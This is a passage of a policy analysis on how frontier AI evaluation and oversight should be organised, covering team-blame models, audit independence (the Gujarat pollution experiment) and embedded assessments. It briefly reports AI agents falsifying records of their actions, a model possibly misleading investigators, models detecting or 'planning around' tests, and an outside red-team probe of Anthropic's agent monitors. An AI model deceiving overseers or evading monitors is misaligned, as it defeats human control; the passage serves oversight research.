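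Holmstrom's remedy is a principal outside the team who does not have to balance the budget. This principal pays everyone in full when the result is good enough and pays no one when it isn't, so a member who slacks risks his whole reward. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, shows that the remedy does not generally work for people who dislike risk. Among contracts that do balance the budget, he finds that a "massacre" contract, which punishes all members but one after a bad result, succeeds in the widest range of conditions. A legislature is unlikely to impose such a contract on an oversight board, but it could give an outsider the power to penalise the board. A joint body that investigates its own mistakes lacks the outsider that Holmstrom's remedy requires.

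### Whether a second checker helps

The political scientist Martin Landau, by contrast, made a respectable case for overlap in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969), when reformers treated duplicate agencies as waste. Engineers build reliable machines out of unreliable parts by installing spares, and Landau thought governments could do the same. If one check misses a flaw with probability 0.2, two independent checks both miss it with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and three with probability 0.008. A few extra checks can therefore greatly reduce the chance of failure, provided that the checks fail for different reasons.

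Evaluators, unlike Landau's parts, decide how hard to work. In another example with invented numbers, a model has a flaw. A careful check takes the checker 5 units of effort and finds the flaw with probability 0.8. If nobody finds it, the blame is 10 on the same scale.

A single checker who carries all the blame will check, because checking reduces expected blame by 0.8 × 10 = 8 and costs 5. If two checkers split the blame equally, each carries 5. When the other doesn't check, checking reduces a checker's expected blame by 0.8 × 5 = 4, which is less than it costs. When the other does check, there is even less blame left to avoid, so neither checks and the flaw goes through.

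Suppose instead that each checker answers in full for their own check, whatever the other finds. Each then faces the same choice as a lone checker. Checking is worth 8 and costs 5, so both check. If their errors are independent, the probability that at least one finds the flaw is 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96. If each misses whatever the other misses, the probability is still 0.8, and the second check costs 5 without making the flaw more likely to be found.

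Making each of the two evaluators bear the full 10 when both fail does not ensure that both check, because each would prefer that the other did the work. If they cannot agree on who will do it, then in the symmetric equilibrium each checks with probability 0.47, which leaves both indifferent between checking and not checking. Together they find the flaw about 61 percent of the time, less often than one evaluator working alone. To reach 96 percent, each evaluator must face a penalty for missing a flaw even when a colleague caught it. That requires separate records of who tested what, which a mixed team that signs one joint report does not leave.

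Michael Ting's *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (2003) studies this problem more generally, with agencies that choose their own policies or levels of effort. He finds that several agencies can do worse than one. Redundancy can help a principal whose aims differ from the agencies', but it helps less if even one agency has aims close to the principal's. For AI, this suggests that a second evaluator is most valuable where the first has doubtful motives, and that evaluators added beside a conscientious public institute may be tempted to leave the work to the institute. Li and Schnedler's *Sharing the Fame but Taking the Blame* (2024) considers when declaring one person responsible solves a free-rider problem. In the example above, it does, because only one checker is then responsible and the detection rate returns to 80 percent.

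The example favors the checkers in two ways. First, it assumes they know a flaw is present. If only one model in ten had such a flaw, a careful check would save even a lone checker only 0.8 in expected blame, and the blame would have to exceed 62.5 for the check to be worth its cost of 5. Second, the example leaves out the harm to the public. A second independent check raises the chance of detection by 0.16, so it is worthwhile only if a missed flaw would cause harm above about 31. The harm would easily exceed that for a model that can break into hospitals, but probably not for a small update to a translation tool.

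Shared blind spots are a serious worry. In the Irregular cases, four developers and their contractor all missed that the test network was open. Evaluators often draw on the same published benchmarks, and a model that hides an ability from one test may hide it from a similar one. A legislature that pays for a second opinion should therefore ask for a different method and, if possible, people with different training.

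### Pooled evidence

The best argument for bringing the parties together is that each may hold evidence that means little by itself. Suppose that one model in a hundred has a dangerous hidden ability. Three parties each notice a different warning sign in the same model, and each sign is ten times as likely to appear with a dangerous model as with a harmless one. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, the odds that the model is dangerous start at 1 to 99, and each sign multiplies them by ten.

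| Warning signs seen together | Odds of danger | Probability of danger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| One | 10 to 99 | about 9% |
| Two | 100 to 99 | about 50% |
| Three | 1,000 to 99 | about 91% |

If each party would delay a release only when it thought danger more likely than not, none would act on a single warning sign. Parties that never share their warning signs therefore allow the release every time, even though together they have strong evidence against it.

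The benefit comes from somebody seeing all three signs, which does not require a joint vote. If the three sit on a board and vote before sharing their evidence, each thinks the danger is 9 percent, and they approve the release unanimously. A single regulator who receives all three reports arrives at the same 91 percent as a well-run board, and then answers for the decision alone. In OpenAI's case, the signs of May, June and early July were all inside one company, and a single competent reader with access to all of them might have been enough.

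Regular meetings between technical staff from different organisations could help them recognise a warning, but they also make double counting more likely. If all three signs trace back to one misread log, they should count as one sign, and the right figure is still 9 percent. Under either design, somebody has to check where each sign came from.

Parties may also withhold information that could hurt them. A developer has a reason to disclose less if it expects disclosure to trigger a stop, or if its rivals would hear what it discloses. A legal duty to disclose, backed by penalties, addresses the first problem. Confidential reports to a public office address the second, and the divided design already provides for them.

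### Who really decides

Joint bodies and divided accountability both assign formal authority, the right to decide. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish this from real authority, the effective control over decisions, which depends on who has the information. A superior who has not worked out the best course will often just approve what an informed subordinate proposes.

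In their model, the superior becomes informed with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*. The superior decides when she is informed and follows the subordinate's advice when only he is, so he has real authority with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*. If a regulator can reach its own view on a fifth of releases and the developer always has one, the developer in effect decides the other four-fifths, even if the statute gives the regulator the final decision. If the regulator hires enough staff to judge three-fifths of releases itself, the developer's share falls to two-fifths.

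Aghion and Tirole list several things that affect a subordinate's real authority, including overload, urgent decisions and having several superiors. All three are present in frontier AI oversight. Evaluators get days to test a model, regulators are understaffed, and a developer may deal with agencies in several countries at once. A joint oversight body could narrow the gap if its members brought expertise. But if the public members attend once a month and the developers' delegates work with the models every day, the delegates will have most of the real authority, and the public members will share the blame for decisions they barely influenced.

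The model also implies that strict oversight has a drawback. Subordinates take more initiative when they have more real authority, so a developer that expects the regulator to overrule it may put less effort into its own safety research. In the model, the superior follows the subordinate's advice because their interests overlap enough to make that better than guessing. A regulator that doubts its interests overlap that much with the developer's can refuse any release it does not understand. The developer then has to explain itself to get approval, which gives the regulator some real authority without hiring more engineers, although this policy will also block some safe AI models.

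### Self-regulation under a threat

Hassabis's proposed joint body is modelled on FINRA, the American brokers' self-regulatory organisation. An industry funds such an organisation to set and enforce rules for its members, usually under a public regulator. DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty analysed this arrangement in *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (2005). In their model, the organisation serves its members' welfare, and it decides how often to investigate them for cheating customers and how to punish those it catches. They show that it investigates less often than customers would want. Firms that otherwise compete gain a kind of market power by controlling enforcement together.

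When the government can also investigate, the organisation enforces more, but only just enough to keep the government from investigating. On this account, the quality of self-regulation depends on how credible the government's threat is. If the government agency that would investigate loses its budget, the organisation should enforce less, even if its own rules and staff stay the same.

An AI oversight board that includes independent experts and officials should be stricter than the members' organization in the model, as long as developers do not dominate it in practice. However, the victims in the model are customers, who choose whom to deal with. The patients of a hospital that an AI agent attacks did not choose to deal with the agent's developer, so the developer loses less business by harming them. The credibility of the government's threat to take over is also hard to judge. The export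 controls that led Anthropic to disable two models in June 2026 show that the American government can act, but a threat to take over testing requires a public body that could do the tests.

### The problem of many hands

Economists ask how blame changes what people do, while the political philosopher Dennis Thompson asked who deserves it. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) he described the "problem of many hands": so many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson held individuals responsible for what they contributed, and he examined their usual excuses, such as that they only gave advice or that someone else would have done the same. He rejected the view that whoever is at the top of the hierarchy is to blame, even for things that person could not have known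 or prevented. He also rejected blaming the group as a whole, because that tends to let off everyone in it.

A voting body gives many people these excuses at once. Suppose its eight eligible members clear a dangerous model by six votes to two. Any one of the six can truthfully say that the model would have gone through without their vote. If blame requires a decisive vote, nobody is to blame. Thompson's approach would still hold each of the six responsible for how they voted given what they knew, but an investigator would need a record of what each of them knew.

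Rosenbacke and colleagues in substance restate Thompson's problem for frontier AI, though they do not cite him. They want a named person responsible for every consequential decision, to avoid the "diffused responsibility of some committees". They propose recording, before a decision takes effect, who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided, and whether anyone could still stop or undo it. In their view, accountability requires both having to explain a decision and facing consequences for it, so naming someone in a record that can change nothing does not make that person accountable.

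Rosenbacke and colleagues accept the objection that a named person will protect themselves, as a surgeon does when he keeps his death rate low by turning away the sickest patients. A licensing official is similarly tempted to be too cautious, because the public will remember a harmful release but may never hear of a useful model the official blocked. They propose reviewing whether the official disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty and answered warnings in writing, rather than how things turned out. This would reduce the pressure towards needless caution, although officials may also learn to document poor decisions well.

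They also admit that a complex failure can't always be traced to one person, and that their theories don't prove the measures would work. Their proposal still leaves some room for joint bodies. A board could publish each member's vote and reasons and name one member to present each case. This would answer much of Thompson's complaint but not Holmstrom's, because members who know that eight others are reading the test results still have a reason to skim them.

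### Public or private auditors

Even a strictly divided design doesn't settle whether a public or private body should do each job. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) propose criteria for choosing in *Public vs Private Bodies*, the study that divides an audit into three steps. They compared nine American auditing regimes in fields such as aviation, finance and telecommunications to find what those with heavy public involvement had in common.

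One framework for deciding who should audit AI companies starts with criticality, which combines how uncertain the risks are, how much harm could fall on outsiders, how costly it is to verify the company's claims, and how sensitive the information is. Where these are high, independence matters most, and a public body or an auditor it appoints should do the work. Where they are low, efficiency matters more, and the job should go to whoever has the staff, expertise and access, or can build them fastest. Market structure also matters, because direct public auditing suits a market with a few large companies and few new models, while a high volume of audits requires private help.

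For advanced AI, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests of models, especially tests that require access to a model's internals. Private firms under public oversight could audit companies' governance and security, and run tests that need only the model's ordinary inputs and outputs. They estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of public employees for this.

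Their criteria fit the models fairly well. When verification costs are high, an evaluator that conceals a flaw is unlikely to be caught, and in the first illustration a low chance of detection made the necessary penalty impossibly large. A public auditor avoids this problem because it has no clients to please. But the evidence for the criteria is weaker than the logic. Stein and colleagues describe who audits in each industry but do not measure whether the audits work. They assume that regimes perform well when the auditor suits the task, so a regime that arose through lobbying or accident counts as much as one that prevents disasters. They list aviation among the fields where public bodies are heavily involved at every step, yet the American regulator let Boeing check much of its own 737 MAX.

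Thurnherr and colleagues adapt the criteria to the narrower job of writing the tests, and add urgency as a criterion. If a risk is close and no adequate test exists, whoever can write one fastest should do it, even if that means somewhat less independence. They also caution against exaggerating the need for secrecy. Much of the work on biological risk, for example, requires no security clearance, because a test can measure how well a model helps with ordinary laboratory problems. Private and academic evaluators can therefore do more of the work than the phrase "national security" might suggest.

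### What would test the theory

Some of the simplifications in these models fit AI badly. The faulty pieces in Tirole's model behave the same during an inspection as at any other time, but an AI system may recognise a test and, as Rosenbacke and colleagues put it, "plan around it". Penalties after the fact work only if someone survives to impose them and the guilty party can pay. Neither is certain in the worst outcomes, which is a reason to rely more on checks beforehand and less on later blame. Most of the models also assume that somebody, usually the agent, knows the truth. Developers of frontier AI are often unsure what their own systems can do, and rewards cannot draw out information that nobody has.

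The predictions in the table could be wrong, and records of evaluations, votes and incidents would be enough to check most of them.

| Source | Prediction for AI oversight | Assumption that fits AI badly |
|---|---|---|
| Tirole | Evaluators that developers choose report fewer serious flaws than assigned evaluators testing the same models | The developer knows about the flaws |
| Laffont and Martimort | Developers conceal less when two authorities gather evidence separately | Each authority has its own means of monitoring |
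| Holmstrom | Members of a joint body each check less as the body grows | Members care only about their share of the reward or blame |
| Landau | Two evaluators with different methods find more flaws than two with the same method | The checks fail independently |
| Ting | Evaluators test less when they know that a capable public institute is testing the same model | Each evaluator knows what the others want |
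| Bayes' rule | Dangerous models are stopped sooner where one office receives every warning | Someone knows how likely danger is and how much each sign should count |
| Aghion and Tirole | Regulators follow the developer's advice more often when time and staff are short | The developer's interests overlap with the public's |
| DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty | A joint body that developers dominate becomes stricter when new legislation looks likely, and laxer when the threat fades | The government could take over enforcement |

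## Does it matter who chooses and pays the evaluator?

Tirole's model predicts that a checker who hopes for more work from the party they check will keep quiet about bad results. Economists have tested this with real auditors, though the auditors inspected factories, not AI models. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports on a two-year field experiment in Gujarat, India, where some plants went on choosing and paying their own pollution auditors and others lost that choice.

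### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 a court order has required many of Gujarat's most polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit to the state's pollution regulator. Each plant hired and paid a private audit firm, whose staff visited three times a year to measure air and water pollution. The system had safeguards on paper. Audit teams needed scientific degrees and had to be recertified every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify a firm that filed false readings.

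Even so, the regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers beforehand that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the sample, cost about 40,000, so many auditors evidently skipped some of the measurements. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a longer account of the project, adds that many of the auditors with the best reputations had cut back or closed their audit business because they could not do accurate work at a profit.

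The sample was 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. A random draw put 233 of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules changed four things:

- The researchers drew each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool of money raised for the study paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
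- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat measurements earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the worst quarter 35,000.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the engineers who repeated the measurements found that 59 percent did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' particle readings were just below the limit (75 to 100 percent of it), compared with only 19 percent of the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, auditors wrongly reported about 29 percent of readings as legal.

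The new rules cut false reports of this kind by about 80 percent, but auditors still put 39 percent of particle readings just below the limit when the true share was about 14 percent. The most useful comparison is within the audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once (9 of 42 in the first year and 15 of 34 in the second). The same firm reported more pollution at plants assigned to it by lot than at plants that had hired it, so better auditors joining the scheme cannot explain the result.

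About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at the others. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the four economists' own research network, gives the reduction as 28 percent. Most of it came from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. A few extreme readings also contributed a good deal to the average, and when Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1 percent, the effect shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

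Honest reports probably led only the dirtiest plants to clean up because those plants had the most to fear from the regulator. When its own inspectors found pollution more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70 percent of cases. It did so in fewer than 10 percent of cases when pollution was below one and a half times the limit. In a parallel experiment, the regulator more than doubled its own inspections at half of a larger group of plants. According to a preliminary analysis by Duflo and colleagues, it issued more citations but not significantly more of its costly penalties, and pollution fell by about half as much as under the audit reform, an effect too small to distinguish from zero.

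### What the experiment cannot settle

The researchers tested the four changes as a package because the sample was too small to test each separately, so nobody knows how much random assignment, the central pool or the repeat checks achieved alone. There is some evidence on the effect of the accuracy bonus, which began a year after the rest. When it began, auditors reported sharply higher pollution at plants under the new rules, while reported pollution at the other plants stayed flat. But the researchers did not randomise the timing, so something else that changed between the two years may explain the rise.

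Duflo and colleagues think each part depends on the others. A plant that can still pick its auditor will look for a lenient one even if a central pool pays the bill, and an auditor nobody checks can pocket a higher fee or share it with the plant. As in the earlier calculation about repeat business, an auditor loses little by being honest when assignment is random, so a modest penalty and one repeat check in five can have much more effect.

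Assigning auditors does not ensure that plants file audits. In both groups of the experiment, about three in ten plants filed none, and many of them escaped punishment. California's new laws would let an AI developer skip an audit without breaking any rule.

How far the result applies to AI is open to dispute. J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India* says it is reasonable to expect similar results from adapted reforms in other audit markets, while the journal article warns that the findings may not apply to other sectors. That caution seems right about the size of the effect. A pollution reading has a true value, and a second team can measure it ten days later. Two competent teams can honestly disagree about whether a model can help someone build a weapon, because the answer depends on the prompts, the software tools and how long they try. This would make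 it hard to design a bonus for accuracy and harder to catch a lenient evaluator. But it also gives an AI evaluator more room to please a client than Gujarat's auditors had, so the basic finding about incentives probably holds.

Gujarat extended the reform to the whole state in 2015. Software now picks the auditor at random, leaving auditors and officials no discretion. Plants still pay for the audits, but the price is fixed and they can't choose a different auditor. Duflo and colleagues estimate that their version cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, though they call these figures far from definitive.

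### Credit ratings and Enron

Gujarat's auditors were mostly small firms selling cheap reports. The history of finance offers little evidence that famous firms, which have more reputation to lose, resist their clients better. Bond issuers usually pay the agencies that rate their bonds, and before the 2008 crash they could in effect shop for the rating they wanted.

Two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite suggest that the payments affected the ratings. Griffin and Tang (2011) found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged collateralised debt obligations (securities backed by pools of debt) more accurately than the business-oriented team that rated them, and that differences between their judgements predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where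 the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Both findings are consistent with Gujarat's, but they are weaker evidence because neither comes from a similar experiment.

In 2008 New York's attorney general got credit rating agencies to agree that issuers would pay them upfront. This stops an issuer from withholding the fee once it sees a poor rating, but the issuer can still take its next bond to another agency.

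Arthur Andersen, one of the leading accounting firms of its day, had a more direct conflict of interest. It earned millions of dollars in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing Enron's accounts. According to *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025), Andersen ignored signs of fraud because it did not want to upset a valuable client. Enron's collapse wiped out thousands of jobs and pensions.

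Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The act restricts the other services that auditors may sell to the companies they audit. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private nonprofit corporation that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, also wanted to make companies change auditors periodically. Congress did not adopt the idea, and companies continued to choose and pay their auditors.

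The PCAOB therefore leaves the conflict of interest in place but makes it riskier for an auditor to give in to it. This divides accountability further, because the audit firm answers for the audit and the PCAOB answers for disciplining the firm. Gujarat's regulator could also strike off dishonest auditors, yet auditors still invented readings. However, its staff mostly treated the audits as a formality, so the case is little evidence of how auditors would behave under a regulator that reads their audits.

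### How AI evaluators get their money

Some AI evaluators, such as Irregular, are businesses that work for the developers. Government institutes have public budgets. METR relies on donations, although developers have also given it access to their models and free tokens, the units they use to measure model usage. In 2024 the Audacious Project, a group of donors, provided about $17 million for METR's work, according to *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (METR, 2024).

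METR's grant was large for a nonprofit but very small compared with the spending of the companies whose models it evaluates. Koivula and Tlaie put the capital spending of the top AI companies at between $19 billion and $100 billion each, so the grant was less than 0.1% of even the lowest figure. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, explains that judging developers' safety arguments takes people who might otherwise work for those developers, so METR has to compete with the developers for staff.

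The Hugging Face investigation shows how quickly the costs grow. TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), citing TIME, reports that it used about $400,000 of credits for OpenAI's models, which OpenAI supplied free. The investigators had planned two days of work but needed six, and they used GPT-5.6 Sol to read more than 70,000 messages from about 1,200 agents. METR could have paid for this many credits once or twice. The whole Audacious grant would have covered the credits for about 42 such investigations, with nothing left for salaries.

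Credits are less tempting than a fee because METR cannot pay its staff with them. But an investigator who relies on credits can do only as much work as the company under investigation is willing to supply them for. In this case the credits also determined which tool the investigators used. A version of GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it "lied or deliberately presented a misleading picture" of the evidence. Paying for the credits would not have solved that problem. Using a rival company's model might have, though OpenAI could reasonably object to sending its internal records to a competitor.

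Evaluators also depend on companies for access. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator behind the state's auditor laws, says evaluators tell her they have to be careful because they want the companies "to let us back in". She asks what they avoid saying as a result. Even an evaluator that charges nothing has this worry, because without access it has nothing to report.

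Evaluators' own careers can also create conflicts of interest. Koivula and Tlaie compare assessors who later join a company they assessed to regulators who move to the firms they once oversaw. They also note that people who leave AI companies to become assessors may still own shares they cannot yet sell, and so profit if their old employer does well. Barnes's account of the job market suggests that moves in both directions are easy.

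Donations avoid most of this, and METR's *Why donate?* presents independent funding as part of how the organisation keeps its research accurate. But donors can stop giving, and those who give because they fear AI may prefer alarming results to reassuring ones, even if they never ask for them. This incentive is not evidence that METR is biased. Such a bias would at least run opposite to the one a developer's fee creates, so a regulator who reads reports from both kinds of evaluator has some protection.

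### Disclosure and cooling-off rules

The mildest remedy is to disclose evaluators' financial ties without changing who pays them. METR has a conflict-of-interest policy and says that its reports disclose any conflict it could not remove. In 2026, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter asking developers to rely on evaluators who disclose their conflicts and keep full editorial control. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the voluntary White House accord on AI safety calls for outside assessments without defining independence, and wants assessors to disclose commercial relationships before they start. She runs an audit firm that sells AI assurance and would probably gain from stricter standards, but she gives a good example of a conflict, in which a firm helps design a developer's safeguards and then reports favourably on them.

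A cooling-off rule would bar evaluators from working for a developer for some time, perhaps a year, after they assessed it. This would weaken one of their ties to the developer, the hope of a job there, but it would also make evaluation a less attractive career when METR and others already struggle to match developers' offers. An exception for junior staff would lessen that problem.

The Gujarat case suggests that disclosure alone may not make audits reliable. Everyone involved knew that the plants paid their auditors and that the reports were unreliable, yet the false readings continued. Disclosure helps those who can discount a doubtful report or ask for a better one, such as a regulator, but not a hospital that a model might attack. None of these rules needs a joint body, because a legislature can write them and a regulator can enforce them.

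### A levy paid into a common fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers pay into a fund, which would select and pay the assessors. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. For each top company, that would be roughly $10 million to $50 million, about what large listed companies pay for financial audits. A developer with $34 billion in such spending would contribute $17 million, as much as METR received from the Audacious Project. Koivula and Tlaie would also rotate assessors after a set period and give them a protected way to report interference. Anthropic has also endorsed paying evaluators from a common pool, according to Jefferson Public Radio.

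A pooled fund would end the direct fee from developer to evaluator, but only if the fund chooses the evaluator and developers cannot withdraw. If the fund merely reimburses whichever evaluator the developer picks, developers can still shop for a favorable one. A compulsory levy would keep developers from withdrawing. In a voluntary fund, a company that dislikes its report can stop contributing, and one that supplies a fifth of the budget may have influence without even threatening to leave.

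Koivula and Tlaie want an independent nonprofit to run the fund with input from industry and civil society, and they want the developers' Frontier Model Forum to help start it. If developers also sat on the committee that picks evaluators, they would collectively regain some of the choice each had given up. A public office could collect the levy and choose the evaluators without them, so the remedy requires reassigning one function but doesn't require a joint body.

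### Assignment by a public body

Under this remedy, which California's experts have asked the state to consider, a public office chooses the evaluator, though the developer may still pay. Gujarat's present system works this way. The benefit comes mainly from stopping the developer from dismissing an evaluator to get a more favorable report or a lower price, rather than from randomness. An official who chose evaluators on merit would achieve that too, but everyone would then have a reason to lobby the official, which a random draw avoids.

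The evaluator's fee also has to be fixed. If an assigned evaluator could negotiate its fee with the developer, the two could agree on the report's content at the same time. A single public office is also enough to set the fee.

### The proposed clearinghouse

In a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose a federal clearinghouse that would accredit AI auditors against minimum standards, fund them through an industry fee and assign them to audits as a neutral intermediary. The memo cites public company audits as a precedent, but its proposal goes further than Congress did after Enron because it would take the choice of auditor away from the company.

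Garcia and Siegel Singh prefer this to direct government testing because they think recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies, and they expect more partisan influence on agencies. Those are fair reasons to leave the testing to private firms, but they also count against the proposal, because the government would directly oversee the clearinghouse's auditors. An administration that wanted lenient audits could press for lenient accreditation.

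Another weakness is that the fee would be voluntary. Developers that expect a bad report or care least about safety are the most likely to stay out. A government could make membership worthwhile, for example by buying only from members, or make it compulsory. Like the PCAOB, the clearinghouse would be a separate body that oversees auditors, and developers, evaluators and regulators would not have to make decisions together.

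| Remedy | Ties it cuts | Ties it leaves | Is a joint body needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and cooling-off rules | Quick moves to a developer's staff | The developer's choice of evaluator, its fees and its control of access | No, a regulator can enforce them |
| Levy and common fund | Direct fees, and the choice of evaluator if the fund selects | Access and later jobs | No, though Koivula and Tlaie would give industry a voice |
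| Public assignment | The power to choose and dismiss the evaluator | Access and later jobs | No, one public office can do it |
| Clearinghouse | Choice and direct fees, for developers that join | Access and later jobs, and every tie at developers that stay out | No, one federal body can do it |

### Objections to taking the choice away

The most practical objection is the shortage of evaluators, especially ones that can test for biological weapons or advanced hacking. If only two are qualified, there is hardly a pool to draw from at random. But the ban on dismissal works even with a single qualified evaluator, because the developer cannot replace it with a worse one.

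Better terms may also increase the supply of evaluators. The fee in the Gujarat experiment was nearly twice the going rate, and in both years more auditors volunteered than the researchers could use. Accurate work had become unprofitable under the old rules, so the payment system itself caused part of the shortage of good auditors. Supply is unlikely to respond as quickly in AI, because Gujarat already had certified auditors with spare capacity, whereas a new evaluator of frontier models has to compete with developers for specialists.

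Poor matching is a second danger. A lottery could send hacking experts to assess a biological risk, or replace a team that had just learned how a company's systems work. An assigning office can avoid the first mistake by drawing only among evaluators qualified for the risk. For the second, Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than one year in complex fields such as financial auditing, where learning a client's books takes time. But longer assignments also give friendships time to form, the problem Tirole described. A fixed term of two or three years, with a different evaluator repeating some of the tests, seems a reasonable compromise.

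Developers may also cooperate grudgingly with an evaluator they did not choose. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when only the law makes them undergo an assessment, and that assessors then find it harder to win support for deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan worries instead that companies will run tests for show without strong legal requirements. Both can be right, and a developer could still hire an evaluator it trusts for advice, as long as a second, assigned evaluator writes the report the regulator relies on.

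The assigner might itself be captured. Random assignment by software helps, because an official who cannot influence the draw has fewer favors to offer, but the pressure then shifts to whoever decides which evaluators enter it. A developer that could keep strict evaluators off the list would benefit whichever evaluator was drawn. This is a reason to separate accreditation from assignment, which the clearinghouse would combine, and to publish both the list and the results of each draw. The repeat checks need protection as well. In Gujarat, the colleges that made them could never audit the same plants, so they could not win those plants as clients, but Duflo and colleagues still warn that checkers and auditors might begin to collude over a longer period. Having a joint body assign evaluators would not obviously make capture less likely, because developers would then have a formal say in who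 evaluates them.

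## How much can outside evaluators see, and on whose terms?

Public assignment and a common fund would stop developers from choosing their evaluators, but developers would still decide what the evaluators see. Gujarat's auditors could measure a factory's smoke themselves, whereas an evaluator of frontier AI depends on the developer for the model, the records of its behavior, and the people who understand both.

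### From the public interface to the company's offices

Most outside evaluators work through an API, which lets software send a model questions and receive its answers. The developer may give them access before release, or supply a version without the usual safeguards, which shows what the model would do for someone who bypassed those safeguards. Such tests can establish that a model can do something dangerous, but they are much weaker evidence that it cannot, because a better prompt or another tool might have brought out the ability.

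With deeper technical access, an evaluator can inspect a model's internal calculations, retrain it, or examine checkpoints, the versions a developer saves during training. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) explain in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that checkpoints matter because a model may learn to follow instructions outwardly while pursuing another aim. This behaviour can increase during training and then disappear from view, so a test of the finished model could miss it. In one phase of training of OpenAI's o3 model, the rate at which the model remarked that it might be under evaluation rose from 2 percent to over 20 percent. An evaluator with only the final version would see this habit but could not tell when it arose.

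None of this shows whether a company notices when its own agents misbehave. To find out, Charnock and colleagues look to the company's infrastructure, staff and documents. An evaluator with access to the infrastructure can test a monitoring system while it runs. Staff know things nobody has written down, and their accounts sometimes contradict the official one. Documents such as incident logs let an evaluator check the company's claims and decide where to look next.

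Any one of these three sources can be misleading. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack, they estimated that about a tenth of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts, and agents had used tricks to falsify the record of their actions in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts reviewed. An evaluator with only the transcripts could not easily tell which ones to trust. Embedded assessment is meant to solve this by giving outsiders the same access to all three sources that an employee has, usually in the developer's offices.

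### The AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to describe how much confidence an audit deserves. The levels differ in how much the auditor takes on trust and how much of the company the audit covers.

At level 1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues called this the peak of current practice and recommended it as the baseline for all frontier AI. They set level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At that level, the auditor sees more non-public information, depends less on the company's statements and examines risks across the whole organisation. Auditors at levels 3 and 4 make still fewer assumptions, and at level 4 they can rule out that the company deceived them about anything material. Brundage and colleagues think neither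 level is feasible yet, for technical and organisational reasons.

So on Brundage and colleagues' account, no audit available today can exclude deliberate deception by the developer. A regulator that licenses a model on the basis of a level 1 report still relies partly on the developer's word, however independent the auditor is. Brundage and colleagues also note that a sound conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a system changes, and they want findings to lapse automatically when their main assumptions stop holding.

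Working on site does not by itself raise an evaluator's level. An evaluator who sits among the engineers but sees only one system, through contacts the company has picked, may be closer to level 1 than to level 2.

### METR's first two assessments

METR carried out the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, to see whether harmful activity would get past it. The employee found several weaknesses Anthropic had not known about, including gaps in the monitors' coverage. METR described one flaw as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Anthropic fixed another in less than 24 hours.

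This is good evidence that outsiders inside a company can find faults its own staff missed. But METR's report does not mention testing what happened after a monitor raised an alarm, the stage at which OpenAI's response failed in June.

The second assessment was METR and Redwood's investigation at OpenAI in July and August. It grew from two days to six because OpenAI agreed to further visits when the investigators wanted to clear up limitations in their drafts. OpenAI also gave them a fuller set of transcripts when they asked, but they could not question the model involved or look directly at the infrastructure data. They had roughly 1,300 transcripts to get through. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that Greenblatt, one of the investigators, later wrote that the analysis they got from AI agents was often wrong, overconfident or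 missing key details.

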